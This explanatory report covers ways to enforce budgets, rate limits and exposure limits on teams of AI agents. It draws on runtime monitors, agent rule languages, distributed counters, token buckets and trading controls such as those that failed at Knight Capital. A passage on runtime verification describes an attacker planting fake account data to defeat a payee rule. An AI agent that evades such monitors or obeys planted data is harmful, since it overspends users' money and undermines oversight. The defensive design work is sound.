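Here □ means "at every moment", ◆ means "now or at some earlier time", and pay(k, a) means that order k costs a dollars. The part in square brackets sets s to the total cost of all orders so far.

A second rule might limit payments to any one supplier to $200 in any seven days:

□ ∀v. ∀s. [SUM a over k, a. ◆[0,7) pay(k, v, a)](s; v) → s ≤ 200

In this rule, v is the supplier, and the v after the semicolon gives each supplier a separate sum. The interval [0,7) limits the sum to payments less than seven days old.

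Without the order's identifier, k, the total could be too low, because the logic treats the payments as a set and counts identical entries once. In an example from Basin and colleagues, Bob withdraws 9 and 3 on day 5 and another 3 on day 8, and a formula without identifiers gives a total of 12 instead of 15. Adding the time of each payment distinguishes the two withdrawals of 3, but not two equal payments made at the same time. An operation key distinguishes the payments in both cases.

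The two rules need different amounts of memory. For the $500 rule, the monitor can store a single number if each order reaches it only once. If it has to detect repeated reports itself, it must also store the keys, and that list grows throughout the project. For the supplier rule, the monitor needs a sum for each supplier and a record of every payment from the last seven days, so that it can subtract each payment once it is a week old. With 50 payments a day to 20 suppliers, it would store 350 payments and up to 20 sums.

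The logic can also express a limit that the user changes partway through. The formula applies the latest limit, meaning the one that no newer limit has replaced, and still counts all earlier spending. If the agents have spent $400 and the user cuts the limit to $300, a rule that applies at every moment is broken immediately, and the monitor could not have prevented this by refusing an order. The user can avoid this by applying the rule only when an agent makes a payment.

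Basin and colleagues tested their monitor on artificial logs. The largest covered 2,000 days and 500 users who each made about five withdrawals a day, or about 5 million withdrawals. The monitor checked the $10,000 rule in 48 seconds, compared with 1,650 seconds for an ordinary database, and its memory use stayed below 50 megabytes however long the log was. That is about 100,000 withdrawals a second, so checking a sum would hardly delay a team of agents. A specialised stream-processing program took 14 seconds but failed on two of the six rules in the study. The monitor only detected violations in finished logs in these tests, but Hublet et al. (2024) note in *Towards an Enforceable GDPR Specification* that tools for enforcing rules in the underlying logic also exist.

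### Rule languages for agents

Several systems from 2025 and 2026 apply these ideas to AI agents. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo, 2026) describes ContrAgent, which turns written rules into automata and checks each tool call before it runs. ContrAgent keeps counts and totals outside the automata, which can stay small because they receive only the answers to questions such as "is the count at most 5?" If ContrAgent refuses a call, it reverses that call's effect on the counters. A budget needs the same reversal so that a refused $120 order doesn't count as spending.

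Xiao and colleagues tested ContrAgent on customer-service tasks in seven areas, such as banking and healthcare. The agent used Gemini 2.5 Flash, an older Google model. Each task had a written procedure that either permitted or forbade the customer's request:

| Method | Permitted tasks completed | Forbidden tasks blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Agent without the procedure | 91% | 32% |
| Procedure included in the prompt | 64% | 94% |
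| Second language model checks each call | 24% | 98% |
| ContrAgent | 90% | 98% |

Prompting and the second model blocked most forbidden requests but also many permitted ones. With a weaker model, prompting blocked only 45% of forbidden requests, while ContrAgent still blocked 98%. The tests measured whether single agents followed procedures, not whether a team stayed within a shared total.

A monitor also needs a record of the facts its rule mentions. Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, ran MonPoly, the monitor that Basin and colleagues had extended, on recorded agent runs. Their rules required an approval before risky actions such as payments. The records from AgentDojo, the test environment with simulated banking and email, contained no approvals, so the rules flagged every risky type of action. As a result, they flagged 70.1%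 of successful attacks but also 29.3% of harmless runs.

None of the three benchmarks in the study recorded times, so Kekatos and colleagues wrote their own logs to test a rule against operating devices three times within six hours. MonPoly flagged the third action when it came within the six hours and allowed the same actions when they were further apart. The test shows that the language can express such a rule, but not how well it would work in practice. Kekatos and colleagues propose that agent software record twelve facts about each event, including its time, recipient and approval. A spending rule would also need the amount, which is not one of the twelve.

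The record must also be trustworthy. Another of their rules allowed bank transfers only to payees who had appeared in earlier account data. An attacker who planted one line of text that looked like account data could defeat this rule in 94% of the runs it would otherwise have flagged. Restricting the rule to payees found in replies to lookups the agent had actually made stopped the attack without reducing detection. A budget monitor should likewise take charges from the gateway's own records, not from text an agent has read.

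*Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) presents FORGE, which checks actions in teams of agents before they take effect. Its rules have no built-in notion of time, so a programmer who wants a rate limit has to track timestamps by hand. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (2025) describes a system whose rules can refer to the results of earlier calls but not of the current one. Any check that runs before a purchase has this restriction, so the admission rule uses the maximum charge.

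Before any agent runs, a programmer can also prove that a rule achieves its purpose. *Tether* (2026) uses a language model to write such proofs and Lean, a proof-checking language, to verify them. The proofs use induction on the trace, showing first that the rule holds at the start and second that no permitted action can break it. The earlier argument for the admission rule has this form. The second step would fail for the looser check, which approves any purchase while the total is below the limit. Tether would look for a counterexample, such as a $400 purchase followed by a $200 one. The paper's example queries concern leaks of secret data, not spending.

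Such a proof assumes that the gateway handles one action at a time. *Stateful Governance for Concurrent Agentic Systems* (2026) contrasts a cap on each transfer with a rule that depends on a team's accumulated spending. It points out that agents may act simultaneously, so the facts behind a decision must still hold when the action takes effect. Otherwise, even a correct rule can approve both orders if they are checked at the same time.

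### Several monitors that each see part of the trace

If A, B and C use separate gateways, no single monitor sees the whole trace. *Decentralized LTL Enforcement* (2021) describes monitors that combine their observations before acting. Each monitor adds its observations to a record of what remains to be checked and passes the record on. For a budget, the record can be a single number. A's gateway passes on $200 for the chairs, B's adds $180 for the monitor, and C's adds $190 for the printer, which would bring the total to $570. The gateways can then refuse the printer before anyone buys it. But every order has to wait for these messages, so the delay is much the same as with a common ledger.

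*Mine Locally, Verify Globally* (2026) points out that messages arriving out of order can also change the result, even if none are lost. Suppose the user lets refunds restore the budget, and the agents spend $300, receive a $100 refund and then spend $250. The net total is $300, then $200, then $450. If the monitor receives the message about the second purchase before the one about the refund, it calculates $550 and reports a breach that never happened. If spending can only rise, a late message can delay the discovery of a breach but can't cause a false report.

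### Counting towards a threshold with few messages

Monitors can exchange far fewer messages if the user needs only a warning when the total gets close to the limit. Cormode (2013), in *The continuous distributed monitoring model*, surveys methods for computing such totals when sending every observation to one place would cost too much. Cormode, Muthukrishnan and Yi, in *Algorithms for Distributed Functional Monitoring* (2008), give a method that works in rounds. Let R be the amount left and k the number of sites:

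1. Each site sends the coordinator a signal for every R/(2k) that it spends.
2. After k signals, the coordinator collects the exact totals from all the sites.
3. The coordinator calculates the new R, sends it to the sites and starts the next round.

The total can't pass the limit during a round. The k signals account for k × R/(2k) = R/2 of spending. The site that sends the last signal has no unreported spending, and each of the other k − 1 sites has less than R/(2k). These unreported amounts add up to less than R/2, so the sites have spent at least R/2 but less than R altogether. Each round therefore reduces the amount left by at least half.

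Suppose A, B and C work at separate sites and use their $500 to pay for model calls that cost about 5 cents each. The user wants a warning somewhere between $450 and $500, so the permitted error, ε, is 10% of the budget. The coordinator raises the alarm when at most half of that, or $25, is left:

| Round | Left at start | Signal for every | A spends | B spends | C spends | Left at end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
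| 1 | $500 | $83.33 | $170 | $84 | $46 | $200 |
| 2 | $200 | $33.33 | $20 | $10 | $100 | $70 |
| 3 | $70 | $11.67 | $14 | $12 | $19 | $25 |

In the first round, A signals twice and B once. In the second, C sends all three signals, and in the third, each site signals once. The coordinator then raises the alarm at $475.

Because the amount left at least halves each time, reaching εB/2 takes at most log₂(2/ε) rounds, rounded up. Each round needs at most 4k messages: k signals, k requests for totals, k replies and k announcements of the new R. The maximum number of messages is therefore:

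4k × log₂(2/ε), with the logarithm rounded up.

For three sites, this gives at most 60 messages with an error of 10%, 96 with an error of 1% and 132 with an error of 0.1%. Each tenfold gain in precision adds only about 40 messages, whereas reporting every 5-cent call would take 10,000. The number of sites matters more, because doubling it doubles the number of messages. With 1,000 sites and an error of 1%, the method could take 32,000 messages, more than the 10,000 needed to report every call.

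Cormode and colleagues prove that no method without randomness can do much better when the error is small. They also give a randomised method in which sites send only a random selection of their signals. The number of messages doesn't depend on the number of sites, but it grows with 1/ε², and the coordinator may occasionally raise the alarm too early or too late.

Threshold counting detects that the total is near the limit but doesn't stop anyone from spending. The proof also assumes that signals arrive immediately and that spending rises in small steps. After an alarm at $475, agents that spend $2 a minute would take more than 12 minutes to use the remaining $25, but at $833 a minute, the rate in Mandiant's case, they would use it in less than two seconds. If the agents bought office equipment instead of model calls, B could order a $180 monitor with only $25 left, and its site would report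 the purchase too late. When Khan tested LiteLLM's check, which runs after each call, the average overshoot equalled the cost of the call that crossed the limit.

To prevent a breach, each site has to stop at a fixed amount, such as R/k, and wait for the coordinator. Each site then has an exclusive share, so budget can be stranded at one site when another needs it. In the second round above, C would have had to stop at $66.67.

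## Limits on rate

A rate limit caps total usage, measured in dollars, requests or tokens of text, in every window of a given length. Because usage stops counting once it falls outside the window, a gateway can often hold a request for a few seconds instead of refusing it. But the gateway has to track when each use happened as well as how large it was.

### Fixed windows, sliding windows and token buckets

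Suppose A, B and C may together send 60 requests a minute. A gateway can count them in three ways:

- A fixed window counts from zero again at the start of each minute.
- A sliding window stores the time of every approved request and counts those from the last 60 seconds.
- A token bucket holds permits, here at most 60. Each request uses up one permit, and the bucket gains one a second until it is full. (These "tokens" have nothing to do with the text that models process.)

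The table shows how many requests each method approves if the bucket starts full and the agents don't retry:

| Time | Requests | Fixed window | Sliding window | Token bucket |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9:00:55 | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| 9:01:05 | 60 | 60 | 0 | 10 |
| 9:01:25 | 30 | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| 9:02:00 | 60 | 60 | 60 | 35 |
| Most in any 60 seconds | | 120 | 60 | 90 |

With a limit of 60 requests per minute, a fixed window can let 120 through in ten seconds if half arrive just before the count restarts and half just after. Twice the limit is the worst case, because any 60-second period overlaps at most two fixed windows. A sliding window enforces the limit exactly, but it rejects every request for a minute after a full burst.

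For a token bucket of size s that refills at rate r, the number of requests in any interval of length t is at most:

s + rt.

The bucket holds at most s permits at the start of the interval and gains at most rt more during it, so at most s + rt can be used. Shenker, Partridge and Guerin (1997), in *Specification of Guaranteed Quality of Service*, an internet standard, use this bound to calculate how long data may have to wait in a network. In the example, the bound for one minute is 60 + 60 = 120. To guarantee at most 60 in every minute, the user could choose a bucket of 10 that refills at 50 a minute, which allows smaller bursts and a lower steady rate. *Token Bucket Rate Limiting*, a textbook chapter, describes combining a small bucket that limits the peak rate with a larger one that limits the average.

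### How much the gateway has to store

An exact sliding window needs a timestamp for every recent request, up to 5,000 for each client if the limit is 5,000 an hour. Cloudflare, which filters traffic for websites, found that this used too many resources. Desgats explains in *How we built rate limiting capable of scaling to millions of domains* that Cloudflare keeps only two counts per client, for the current minute and the previous one. Suppose a client sent 42 requests in the previous minute and has sent 18 in the first 15 seconds of this one. The last 60 seconds include three quarters of the previous minute, so the estimate is 42 × 0.75 + 18 = 49.5.

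In an analysis of 400 million requests from 270,000 sources, this method wrongly approved or refused 0.003% of requests, but it assumes that clients spread their requests evenly over the previous minute. In the table's example, all 60 came in the last five seconds of that minute. The method would estimate 55 requests at 9:01:05 and approve 5 more, then approve another 20 at 9:01:25, for a total of 85 in 30 seconds. An orchestrator that starts its sub-agents at the same time can easily produce such a burst, so Cloudflare's error rate may not apply to agents.

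A token bucket needs even less storage. *Scaling Our Rate Limits to Prepare for a Billion Active Certificates* (Frank, 2025) describes its use at Let's Encrypt, which issues more than 340,000 security certificates an hour to websites. To enforce its limits, the service used to count rows in a database, mostly over windows of a week. This strained the database, and a customer who repeated one request could use up the allowance in moments and then have to wait for days.

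The replacement stores a single time for each limit, the moment when the next request would be due at a steady rate. If T is the normal gap between requests and τ is how early a request may come, the rule is:

approve if now ≥ due − τ, then set due to max(now, due) + T.

With a gap of one second and a tolerance of two, a client that has been idle can send three requests at once. These move the due time three seconds ahead, so the software refuses a fourth request and can tell the client to wait one second. After the change, database operations fell by 80%, and the new store handled more than 30 million due times without a noticeable slowdown.

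### Dividing a token bucket among gateways

If n gateways can't consult a common bucket before every request, the user can give each one a smaller bucket. Let gateway i have size sᵢ and refill rate rᵢ. If the sizes add up to s and the rates to r, then in any interval of length t the gateways together approve at most:

(s₁ + r₁t) + … + (sₙ + rₙt) = s + rt.

Splitting a rate limit across gateways requires dividing both the bucket size and the refill rate. If three gateways each kept the full bucket of 60, they could approve 180 requests at once, even if each bucket refilled at only 20 a minute.

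The division works like exclusive shares of a fixed budget, but uneven traffic wastes more because unspent money stays available, while permits that overflow a full bucket are lost. Suppose each of the three gateways has a bucket that holds 20 permits and refills at 20 a minute, and only A is busy. If the buckets start full, A can send 40 requests in the first minute and 20 a minute after that, while B and C together lose 40 permits a minute.

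Splitting a bucket can also block large requests permanently. If a bucket for 30,000 tokens of text becomes three buckets of 10,000, a request with 15,000 tokens can never pass, although it would have fitted in the original bucket.

### Limiting the combined rate of many sites

Raghavan, Vishwanath and colleagues (2007), in *Cloud Control with Distributed Rate Limiting*, looked for a way to shift capacity to busy data centres. In their example, a company with ten data centres wants a service to use at most 100 megabits per second (Mbps) in total. If each centre allows 100 Mbps, the total can reach 1,000 Mbps. If each allows 10 Mbps, the service can use its full allowance only when traffic is split evenly across the centres.

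In their designs, a limiter at each site measures local traffic at short intervals and sends the figure to a few other limiters chosen at random. They compared three ways of using these reports:

- With a global token bucket, each site's bucket refills at the full global rate. The limiter removes permits for local traffic and for the traffic it estimates at the other sites.
- With global random drop, each limiter discards packets of data with probability (demand − limit) / demand. If total demand is 12.5 Mbps and the limit is 10, it discards 20%.
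- With flow proportional share, each site has its own token bucket, and its refill rate depends on how many active connections the site has, with less weight for connections that something else is slowing down.

The first test set a joint limit of 10 Mbps for two sites, one with three connections and the other with seven. All three designs kept the total near 10 Mbps over one-second periods, though the first two were uneven over tenths of a second. The global token bucket gave almost all the capacity to the site with seven connections. Its fairness score was about 0.7, where 1 means equal shares and 0.7 means seven connections share everything equally and three get nothing. The other two designs were at least about as fair as a single central bucket.

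Random drop depended heavily on recent reports. When connections joined one by one at five sites, it matched a central bucket with reports every 50 milliseconds but not every 500. With more than 50 sites, it failed to hold the limit at all. Flow proportional share worked with the slower reports and held a 50 Mbps limit across 490 sites, because the number of connections changes more slowly than the traffic on them. With 5,000 connections at two sites and a 50 Mbps limit, random drop delivered 53 Mbps and flow proportional share 46, compared with 51 for a central bucket.

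In a test on ten servers across North America with a shared limit of 5 Mbps, all the demand moved to four of the servers after 30 seconds. Giving each server a fixed tenth of the limit would have allowed those four only 2 Mbps together. Flow proportional share delivered the full 5 Mbps, with occasional bursts above it. Raghavan and colleagues conclude that no distributed limiter can be both perfectly accurate and perfectly responsive, because a site can't adjust to demand elsewhere until it receives information about that demand.

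If the sites all lose contact with one another, each may use the whole limit, so N sites can together use N times the limit. The proposed remedy is for each limiter to reduce the limit it applies by 1/N of the full limit for every site it can't reach. If a partition separates four of ten sites from the other six, the two groups then use at most 40% and 60% of the limit. Total use may still exceed the limit until the limiters detect the partition.

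These results come from network connections whose senders slow down when packets are lost. An agent in a retry loop may speed up instead. A brief excess is harmless on most networks, but not when each unit is a purchase. The more useful lesson for agents is to divide capacity according to something that changes slowly, such as the number of active agents at each gateway.

Of the two later production systems, Let's Encrypt avoids the problem by keeping its limits in a shared store. Cloudflare avoids it by counting separately in each data centre, because reporting to one central point would take too long and a failure there would affect everyone. Desgats notes that traffic from one internet address normally reaches the same data centre, so a local count is enough to limit that address. But a team whose agents connect from three continents could get three separate allowances.

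### Sub-agents behind one account

Model providers apply their rate limits to accounts, not to individual agents. OpenAI sets them for each organisation and project, and Google for each project, so giving A, B and C separate access keys within a project doesn't give them more capacity.

According to Anthropic's *Rate limits*, the company enforces its limits with token buckets, and its lowest standard limits for Claude Fable 5.2 are 4,000 requests, 500,000 input tokens and 100,000 output tokens a minute. If 1,000 agents shared these limits equally, each would have 500 input tokens a minute. Input that the provider has already cached doesn't count toward the input limit, so a team that gets 80% of its input from the cache can send five times as much input in total.

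An organisation can divide its account into workspaces with their own limits. In Anthropic's example, the organisation may use 40,000 input tokens a minute and one workspace may use at most 30,000 of them. Other workspaces can use the remaining 10,000 and whatever the first leaves unused. The organisation's limit applies even if the workspace limits add up to more. Each request must fit within both its workspace's limit and the organisation's, as with the shared accounting described earlier for delegated budgets.

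Providers differ in how they count output toward rate limits. OpenAI advises developers to set the maximum answer length close to the length they expect, because a high maximum counts against the rate limit even if the answer is short. Anthropic counts output only as the model produces it. A gateway that sets a high maximum may therefore lose capacity with OpenAI but not with Anthropic.

A team can also have requests refused while its average rate is below the limit. Both companies warn that they may enforce a limit of 60 requests a minute as one a second. They also limit how fast usage may grow. OpenAI's rule of thumb is that traffic above a million input tokens a minute should grow by at most 50% every 15 minutes, so going from one million to five million takes about an hour. An orchestrator that needs hundreds of sub-agents may have to stagger their starts.

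### Retries that all restart together

Suppose a bucket holds 10 permits and gains one a second, and 40 sub-agents each send a request at once. The provider approves 10 and refuses 30. If all 30 retry ten seconds later, the bucket has only 10 permits again, so 20 fail. After two more rounds every request has succeeded, but the agents have sent 100 requests to complete 40 calls. If they had spread their retries over the 30 seconds, most of those retries would have succeeded the first time.

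OpenAI therefore recommends treating the waiting time in an error message as a minimum and adding a small random delay. If the message doesn't include a waiting time, the agent should wait longer after each failure, again with some randomness. Refused requests count towards the per-minute limit, so agents that keep resending them can prolong their own delay.

Retries also multiply when several layers of software make them. If a provider's library makes three attempts, the program around it runs the library three times, and the agent tries its tool call four times, one task can send 36 requests. A gateway that handles the whole team's traffic can avoid this by making all the retries itself and releasing waiting requests one at a time.

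Rate limits slow futile retries but don't stop them. At Let's Encrypt, clients with expired domains or faulty settings made nearly half of all order attempts and almost never succeeded. Frank reports that the service began counting consecutive failures and pausing these clients, which considerably reduced the load.

Waiting also doesn't help when a request is refused because of a spending cap. Anthropic returns the same error type for a temporary rate limit and for its monthly spending cap, but the spending cap error doesn't include a waiting time, and it lasts until the next month or until the customer gets a higher cap. OpenAI's *Troubleshooting API rate limits and 429 errors* lists separate codes for the two cases. The gateway should read the code before it lets an agent retry.

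### Why clocks matter

A lifetime total depends only on the amounts spent. If A spends $200 and B spends $180, the total is $380 whatever times their gateways record. A rate limit also depends on when the charges happened, so gateways whose clocks differ can allow spending above the limit.

Suppose two gateways, A and B, use a shared list of approved requests to enforce a limit of 60 a minute, and B's clock is 40 seconds ahead of A's. A approves 60 requests at 9:00:00. Twenty-five seconds later, B's clock shows 9:01:05, so B treats those requests as more than a minute old and approves another 60. The team has sent 120 requests in 25 seconds. With the due-time rule, a clock difference of δ can allow up to r × δ extra requests, or 40 here at one request a second. Taking all timestamps from the shared store's clock prevents both errors.

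Separate token buckets avoid most of this problem because each gateway measures only the time elapsed on its own clock. A clock that runs 0.01% fast adds 0.01% to the refill rate. A sudden clock correction is more dangerous because a one-minute jump forward could refill the bucket at once. The gateway should therefore use a timer that such corrections don't affect.

Delays on the way to the provider can cause a breach even with perfect clocks. *Token Bucket Rate Limiting* points out that traffic can obey a limit at one point in a network and break it further along, after congestion bunches it together. If the gateway releases one request a second but the network holds five and delivers them together, the provider may refuse some. Setting the gateway's rate slightly below the provider's helps only if the provider's bucket can absorb a small burst.

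### Why a rate limit doesn't cap total spending

The bound s + rt grows for as long as the agents run. At a steady $10 an hour, they would spend the office's $500 in 50 hours and $7,200 in a 30-day month without breaking the rate limit.

Providers' token limits are even looser as limits on spending. At the $15 per million output tokens from earlier examples, 100,000 tokens a minute cost $1.50 a minute, or $64,800 in 30 days, excluding input. Cached input adds to the bill but doesn't count towards Anthropic's default input limits. Providers therefore set separate spending limits. Anthropic's lowest standard tier has a monthly cap of $500, which agents generating 100,000 output tokens a minute would reach in less than six hours. Google also limits the rate of spending on some accounts to protect them against unexpected charges.

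A monthly cap is a fixed window, so agents with a $500 cap could spend $500 just before midnight on the last day of the month and another $500 just after. If the user means $500 for the whole project, only a ledger that never resets can enforce it.

A rate limit is still a useful second safeguard when charges reach the ledger late. The earlier estimate of the overshoot depends on how fast agents can spend, which is hard to predict for a faulty agent. If the gateway deducts each call's maximum charge from a bucket of $10 that refills at $1 a minute, the agents can spend at most $20 during a 10-minute billing delay, even in a runaway loop. With a one-day delay, the same bucket would allow $1,450.

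## Limits on exposure and the controls used before a trade

Exposure can rise and fall, like usage under a rate limit, but it changes with trades, cancellations and market prices instead of time. Securities firms have to keep their exposure within limits while their software sends orders to many exchanges at once, and US and EU rules require them to check orders before sending them. These checks are a well-established model for a gateway that limits a team of AI agents, although they rely on features of financial markets that agent systems often lack.

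### Held positions and open orders

A trading firm can lose money on shares it already holds and on orders that an exchange may still carry out, so its exposure includes both. For one company's shares, let H be the value of the shares held, b the value of open orders to buy and s the value of open orders to sell. Depending on which orders go through, the firm could end up with anything from H − s to H + b. Its exposure is the worse of these two outcomes:

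exposure = max(|H + b|, |H − s|).

H is negative if the firm has sold short, meaning it has sold borrowed shares and must buy them back later. For several companies, the simplest total is the sum of the exposures to each.

Suppose A, B and C now trade one company's shares for the user, who limits their joint exposure to $500. The share price stays the same throughout:

| Step | Held | Open purchases | Open sales | Exposure |
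|---|---|---|---|---|
| A orders $300 of shares | $0 | $300 | $0 | $300 |
| A's purchase goes through | $300 | $0 | $0 | $300 |
| B orders $150 | $300 | $150 | $0 | $450 |
| A offers $200 of its shares for sale | $300 | $150 | $200 | $450 |
| C requests $200 and the gateway refuses | $300 | $150 | $200 | $450 |
| A's sale goes through | $100 | $150 | $0 | $250 |
| C orders $200 | $100 | $350 | $0 | $450 |
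| B asks to cancel its order | $100 | $350 | $0 | $450 |
| The exchange confirms the cancellation | $100 | $200 | $0 | $300 |

The gateway counts the full value of an open purchase toward exposure, much as a ledger reserves an order's maximum charge. It doesn't subtract A's sale until it goes through, because A may not find a buyer. The agents order $650 of shares in total, but their exposure never exceeds $450.

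B's cancellation also has no effect until the exchange confirms it, because the exchange may already have carried out the order when the request arrives. If the gateway reduced exposure to $300 as soon as B asked to cancel, it could approve another $200 purchase by A. If B's order had already gone through, the agents could end up with $100 + $150 + $200 + $200 = $650 of shares.

### Why exposure is harder to limit than spending

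A gateway can keep spending within a limit by refusing orders, but it can't stop exposure from rising when prices do. If the agents hold $450 of shares and the price rises by 20%, they hold $540 without having placed another order. The user can leave some room below the limit or have the agents sell when the price rises, but a large holder that sells quickly may push down the price it receives.

Open sell orders can also create exposure. If the agents hold $100 of shares and the exchange carries out $700 of sell orders, they are $600 short. The $600 measures the size of the short position, but the possible loss has no maximum because the price at which the agents must buy the shares back can rise without limit. On shares they own, they can lose no more than the shares are worth.

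Netting subtracts short positions from long ones, and the resulting net exposure is a good measure of risk only while the prices of those positions move together. Suppose agent A holds $400 of shares in one computer maker and agent B is short $400 of shares in another. Their gross exposure is $800 and their net exposure is zero. If both prices fall by 10%, A's loss and B's gain cancel out. If the price of A's shares falls by 10% and the price of the shares B is short rises by 10%, the agents lose $80 between them.

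With netting, an agent can break the group's limit by reducing its own risk. If the limit on net exposure is $300 and B closes its short position, B's own exposure falls to zero but the group's rises from zero to $400. A gateway that checked only B's account would allow the trade. Exclusive shares avoid this if each agent's gross exposure must stay within its own share, but then the agents get no credit for positions that offset each other.

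### The US market access rule

Exchanges accept orders directly only from members or subscribers, so most investors trade through a broker. In 2010 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator, adopted Rule 15c3-5, the market access rule, which makes the broker responsible for checking those orders. *17 CFR § 240.15c3–5* (2011) requires the broker to reject an order that would exceed a pre-set credit or capital threshold "in the aggregate for each customer and the broker or dealer". The broker must also reject apparent duplicates and orders with unreasonable prices or sizes, whether the problem is in one order or in several over a short period.

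The SEC staff's *Responses to Frequently Asked Questions Concerning Risk Management Controls* (2014) states that a broker may not meet the requirement to prevent excessive orders by letting one through and immediately trying to cancel it ("chase and cancel"), because the order might trade first. The SEC's release adopting the rule, which the staff quote, calls for automated checks before the broker routes an order to an exchange.

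The broker must have direct and exclusive control of the financial checks. A customer can't raise its own limit, and neither can a company that belongs to the same group as the broker. The software may run on the customer's premises, but the broker must then monitor it closely to make sure nobody else can change it. If a limit blocks an order, the broker may raise the limit, but it must follow its supervisory procedures and record its reasons. The broker's chief executive must certify every year that the controls comply with the rule.

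The rule lets the broker choose the size of each limit, but the broker must be able to justify the choice. When a broker's customer is another broker, the first broker limits the second's total and doesn't have to set separate limits for the second broker's customers. Delegated budgets work the same way.

A limit under the rule may cover only part of a customer's risk. The SEC's staff give the example of a broker that sets a customer's limit at $5 million. Only orders for securities sent to exchanges and similar trading systems have to count against it, not futures or swaps, which are contracts whose value depends on the price of something else. The broker should take the customer's futures and swaps into account when it sets the limit, but if the swaps later double, the automatic check won't reflect the change.

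### Dividing the limit and correcting the total

A broker that sends orders to several exchanges may use a separate control at each one. The SEC's staff say that the broker must coordinate these controls, and the adopting release accepts sub-limits that add up to the customer's total. For example, a broker could divide a $5 million limit into $2 million for each of two exchanges and $1 million for a third. Because these shares are exclusive, part of the limit can go unused at one exchange while orders at another are blocked. The broker may adjust the sub-limits during the day, but it should lower one before raising another, as in the demarcation protocol.

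Trade reports keep the total accurate. When a purchase goes through, the firm moves it from open orders to holdings and replaces the order's maximum price with the actual one. The market access rule requires that surveillance staff receive these reports immediately. EU rules require firms to compare their own trading logs with the records of exchanges, brokers and clearing houses, and to do so in real time if those records are provided in real time. A firm that relied only on its own log could miss a trade whose confirmation got lost.

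### European rules and kill switches

The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017), known as RTS 6, covers firms that trade by algorithm. The checks it lists include limits on an order's price, value and volume and on the number of messages a firm sends. The firm must count every order towards these limits as soon as it sends the order, which keeps the balances from going out of date.

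RTS 6 also requires a throttle that disables the trading system after a set number of repeated executions, until a designated member of staff turns it back on. A similar control could have stopped the agent in Mandiant's case long before its 15,000th call. A firm may send an order that its controls have blocked only for a specific trade and in exceptional circumstances, after the risk department has verified the request and a named person has authorised it.

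The US rule puts more weight on the customer's total, while RTS 6 requires exposure controls "where appropriate" for clients, traders, desks and the whole firm. RTS 6 is stricter about monitoring. Alerts must appear within five seconds, and someone independent of the trader must also watch the algorithm.

A kill switch is an emergency control that cancels unexecuted orders. Under RTS 6, a firm must be able to immediately cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders at every exchange. It must also be able to identify the algorithm and the trader or client behind each order, so it can stop one without stopping the rest.

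A kill switch doesn't undo completed trades. Suppose the user had pressed one in the example above when the agents held $100 of shares and had $350 of open purchases. Exposure would fall to $100 if every cancellation arrived in time, but the agents would hold $450 of shares if they all arrived too late. The gateway should block new orders before it cancels the old ones, because an agent that sees its order disappear may send another. Selling everything at once can disturb the market, so RTS 6 requires firms to be able to shut down an algorithm without causing disorderly trading.

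The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA) reviewed firms' checks in 2024, following a sudden crash in Nordic markets in 2022. It found that most firms had built such checks into their trading, but that practices differed and were not always robust. ESMA's *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026) responds with non-binding guidance, some of which bears directly on AI agents:

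- Trading still counts as algorithmic if a person approves each order, as long as software has chosen its price, timing or quantity.
- A firm should consider testing an algorithm again after retraining a machine-learning component or replacing an outside supplier. Small changes can also add up to one that requires a new test.
- A firm that uses another company's algorithm remains fully responsible for following the rules, and must be able to suspend the algorithm without that company's consent.

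RTS 6 doesn't mention AI. But ESMA expects firms to consider AI's influence on their algorithms in their annual self-assessments, according to *Algorithmic trading and artificial intelligence*, the law firm Macfarlanes' summary of the briefing.

### Knight Capital

Knight Capital was a US broker that handled about a tenth of all trading in listed US shares. On 1 August 2012 its software misread 212 small customer orders and sent millions of orders to the market in 45 minutes. Knight lost more than $460 million. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a settlement in which Knight neither admitted nor denied the findings, explains why the firm's limits didn't stop the orders.

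Knight's SMARS program divided each customer order into smaller "child" orders and sent them to exchanges. SMARS still contained an old function that Knight had stopped using in 2003. When switched on, the function sent child orders until a counter showed that the customer's order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the program and didn't retest the old function. In July 2012 a technician installed new software on seven of Knight's eight SMARS servers but missed the eighth. The new software reused a setting that had once switched on the old function, so the eighth server started sending child orders with no working counter to stop it. Another part of Knight's system had recorded that the customers' orders were complete, but SMARS didn't receive that information.

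Knight bought and sold 397 million shares in about 4 million trades, or roughly 100 shares per trade. A limit on the size of each order would therefore have caught few of them, if any. Several other controls also failed:

- Some trading groups had position limits, but these left out open orders.
- The account that collected the unexplained trades had a limit of $2 million, but Knight hadn't connected it to anything that could block an order.
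- The main monitoring screen showed positions only after trades had happened. It didn't show the limits or send alerts, and it fell behind when trading was heavy.
- Knight checked customers' orders before they entered SMARS, but it didn't compare the orders leaving SMARS with those that had entered.

By the end, Knight had bought about $3.5 billion of some shares and sold short about $3.15 billion of others. Its gross position was about $6.65 billion, more than 3,000 times the account's limit. Its net position was only about $350 million, less than Knight's eventual loss, so a limit on net exposure would have relied on a figure that greatly understated the problem.

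Knight's gross position grew by about $2.5 million a second on average and would have reached a $2 million limit in less than a second. Even the five-second alert that RTS 6 now requires would have come after about $12 million of trades. Only an automatic check on outgoing orders could have kept Knight close to its limit.

Staff also had no procedure for disconnecting a faulty system. Knight's software had sent them 97 emails mentioning the error before the market opened, but nobody acted on them. While trying to fix the problem, the technology team removed the new software from the seven servers that were working correctly, which made those servers send excess orders too. The SEC (2013) announced a $12 million penalty in its first enforcement action under the market access rule.

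Knight had reviewed its controls when the rule took effect. According to the SEC, the review mostly listed the existing controls and confirmed that they worked as intended, without considering what would happen if SMARS failed. A gateway for AI agents could have the same weakness. If a program after the gateway retries failed calls, one approved request may become many payments. The check has to come after the last component that can repeat or divide an action.

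### Archegos

Archegos Capital Management was a private firm that invested the money of its founder, Bill Hwang. It built its positions largely through total return swaps, in which a bank pays the client any gain on a share and the client pays the bank any loss. The client deposits only a fraction of the share's value as margin. At 7.5% margin, a $75 million deposit supports a $1 billion position.

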